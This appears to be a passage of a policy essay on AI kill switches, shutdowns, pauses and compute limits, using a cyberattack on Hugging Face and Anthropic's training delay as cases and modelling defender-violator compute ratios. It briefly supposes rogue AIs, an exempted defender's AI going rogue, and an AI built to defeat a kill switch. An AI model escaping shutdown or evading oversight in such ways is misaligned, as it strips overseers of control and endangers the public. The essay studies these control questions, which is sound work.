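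Hugging Face wanted to use AI to assess the attack, but ran into the safeguards on American models. Bomey and Sabin report that it couldn't use Mythos, which Anthropic had designed to limit how it answers certain cybersecurity requests. The limits were meant to prevent misuse, but a victim and an attacker can ask much the same question about how an attack worked. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model instead.

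This is good evidence that rules which bind only some AIs can deprive defenders of tools. The safeguards on American models hindered the victim without stopping the attack. If every country had imposed the same safeguards, Hugging Face might have had no capable model to use.

The case is much weaker evidence that some actors would ignore a kill switch. OpenAI had no wish to attack Hugging Face and would presumably have obeyed an order to stop. It hadn't released the model, so probably no other company could run it. If so, a switch at OpenAI could have stopped the attackers without taking any AI away from Hugging Face.

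The incident also doesn't show that a defender needs AI as strong as the attacker's. Chinese models usually trail American ones by several months, yet a Chinese model was good enough to help here. But examining an attack is probably easier than stopping one in progress, so a weaker model might not be enough next time.

A worldwide shutdown would have stopped both the attackers and the Chinese model. The investigators would have had to work more slowly, but ending the attack a few days earlier would probably have been worth it. Slowing the investigators would do much more harm if the shutdown missed the attackers.

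Neither the existing safeguard nor the proposed one fit this incident well. DW notes that several large AI companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to show new tools to the American authorities before release, but that this wouldn't stop a model that was still in testing. Sobel's clause had a similar gap, because it covered only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain.

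### Anthropic's delay

A company can also restrain itself without an order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to give itself time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research is continuing.

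Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

The median estimate from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). That is about a twentieth of the delay's length.

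A simple rule helps explain how the effect could be so small. When one developer slows down, the date at which anyone reaches a given capability moves by

the developer's delay or its lead over the next developer, whichever is smaller.

A six-week delay by Anthropic would gain the world one week if Anthropic were a week ahead of everyone else, and nothing if it were level with OpenAI or behind. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were roughly tied in November, so a gain of a few days is plausible. If all the leading developers waited six weeks, the gain could be close to six weeks.

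The estimate supports Abu-Mostafa's view that someone else will develop the technology, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's restraint lets bad guys take the lead. The companies best placed to overtake Anthropic are OpenAI and Google, and defenders can still use Anthropic's existing models. At the usual rate, six weeks of progress adds less than two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A joint delay would do more to help violators catch up. If every closed developer stopped for six weeks and the open-weight developers continued at full speed, the open-weight models' lag would shrink from about 17 weeks to 11. In practice it would probably shrink by less, because some open-weight developers learn from the outputs of closed models.

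Longer pauses are riskier. In the invented world with 95 units against 5, if the defenders stopped adding compute and the violators doubled theirs every year, a six-week pause would reduce the defenders' advantage from 19 to 1 to about 17.5 to 1, and the advantage would disappear after a little more than four years. This is a good reason to set an end date for a pause that only some actors observe, but it doesn't justify rejecting every short pause.

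### Stopping the violators and sparing the defenders

The obvious reply to the "fight fire with fire" argument is to aim the switch at the violators. In the example, stopping half of them doubles the defenders' advantage to 38 to 1. But they would be hard to find, because that half uses only a fortieth of the world's compute.

But the aim doesn't have to be very accurate when defenders greatly outnumber violators. If investigators stopped 10 units of innocent owners' compute for every unit of the violators', they would leave 70 units against 2.5, or 28 to 1. They could stop up to 19 units of innocent owners' compute for every unit of the violators' before the ratio fell below its original level. Courts and governments would still want far better aim than this, because these mistakes would be terrible for the innocent owners.

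Some tools for targeting particular AI agents are already arriving. According to Bomey and Sabin, Nvidia announced an open-source platform in September for monitoring agents and potentially quarantining them, with more than 100 other companies involved. The platform should help companies that want to control their own agents, but a violator has no reason to install it.

Governments could also exempt some defenders from a general shutdown. If 10 units of defensive AI kept running while every other law-abiding owner stopped, and violators still had all 5 of their units, the defenders' advantage would be only 2 to 1. If the shutdown also stopped 90% of the violators' units, the advantage would be 20 to 1. So a small exemption can be enough, but only if the switch works on most of the violators.

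The Hugging Face case suggests that exemptions should go to companies that defend hospitals, power grids and widely used software, and to victims of attacks. The companies could register in advance, and the victims could get emergency access within hours. Attackers would apply too. If 50 applied and officials caught 98% of them, one would still get permission to run a powerful AI when most of its potential opponents had none. Officials should therefore keep checking what the exempted AIs are doing.

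### Having a switch without using it

A government that has a switch can also decide to leave it alone. Imagine that 80% of emergencies involve a rogue AI on law-abiding owners' machines, and that a shutdown would reduce the harm from 100 to 10. The other 20% involve violators who would ignore the order, and a shutdown would raise the harm from 100 to 300. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Policy | Average harm |
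|---|---|
| Never use the switch | 100 |
| Always use it | 68 |
| Use it only when officials think the AI is on law-abiding owners' machines, and they are right 90% of the time | 39 |

Always using the switch makes the worst case three times as bad but reduces the average harm. Doing nothing becomes the better choice if violators cause more than about 31% of emergencies. Officials who can usually tell whether violators are responsible do much better than a fixed rule of always or never using the switch. In RAND's exercise, though, participants didn't learn for a week that the culprit was a rogue AI, so assuming 90% accuracy may be too optimistic at the start of a crisis.

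Being able to leave a kill switch unused is worth less to defenders if an enemy can trigger it. In the June debate in Parliament, Matt Western, who chairs the committee on national security strategy, said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Someone might have been able to use them to disable whole public transport networks. If violators gained control of an AI kill switch, they could turn off all 95 units of the defenders' compute and keep their own 5. This is the most dangerous version of the problem and another reason to avoid a single master switch.

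### Limits that both sides can check

Rival governments could avoid disarming unilaterally by reducing their AI together. If both sides really stopped 90% of their compute, the defenders' advantage would stay at 19 to 1. If the violators stopped only half of theirs, the defenders would have 9.5 units against 2.5, an advantage of 3.8 to 1.

They can limit this risk by moving in stages. Each side could switch off a fifth of its compute, let inspectors confirm it, and only then continue. If the violators switched nothing off in the first stage, the defenders would still have 76 units against 5, or about 15 to 1, and could switch the rest back on.

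Deeper cuts need better inspections. If the violators hide one extra unit that inspectors never find, the defenders still lead comfortably, by 9.5 units to 1.5, after both sides cut their declared compute by 90%. After cuts of 99%, the defenders are slightly behind, with 0.95 units to the violators' 1.05. An agreement to switch off nearly everything would therefore need inspectors who could find almost every hidden chip, or would have to let some defenders keep running.

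Criminals wouldn't sign such an agreement, but they mostly have to buy, rent or steal their computing power from companies in countries that might sign. The agreement would address O'Malley's worry about China more directly than Abu-Mostafa's worry about bad guys in general.

### When the exempted defender is the danger

Whoever keeps their AI running during a shutdown becomes much more powerful. In the example where 10 units of defensive AI face 0.5 units of violators, the defenders have 95% of the AI still running. They had the same share before the shutdown, but it might have been split among hundreds of companies and governments. If one agency now holds all 10 units, it is close to being a singleton. Its AI could also go rogue when nobody else has an AI to stop it.

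Keeping every defender switched on avoids this concentration of power, but it doesn't guarantee protection. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne point out that even if AI's ability to protect people keeps pace with its ability to harm them, one will sometimes get ahead of the other by chance. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but if he falls behind even briefly, Luthor can cause a disaster, and a later disaster will be worse because Luthor will be stronger.

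The danger from such lapses depends on how often they happen. If the defenders had a 2% chance of falling behind each year, the chance of it happening at least once in 30 years would be about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 3%. A large lead therefore makes "fight fire with fire" much safer than a narrow one, provided that one short lapse among many isn't fatal.

Cappelen and his co-authors offer another reason why a kill switch might make the worst case worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Similarly, a safety measure that delays the first AI disaster may mean that AI is more powerful when the disaster happens. A kill switch that reliably ended small incidents could have this effect if it made developers confident enough to build an AI that could defeat the switch.

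The comparison assumes that a disaster is bound to happen and that people won't learn enough from smaller incidents to prevent it. Companies can learn from those incidents, as OpenAI did when it changed its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. A switch that ends an incident early doesn't prevent this learning as long as the company has to report what happened.

Governments could reduce the danger from exempted defenders by dividing the exemption among several organisations. If five organisations in different countries had 2 units each, any one of them would outmatch the violators' 0.5 units by 4 to 1, and the other four together would outmatch a defender that went rogue by the same margin. The organisations should use different models where possible. Each exemption should end after a few weeks unless the other governments agree to renew it, and someone outside each organisation should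 be able to shut down its AIs.
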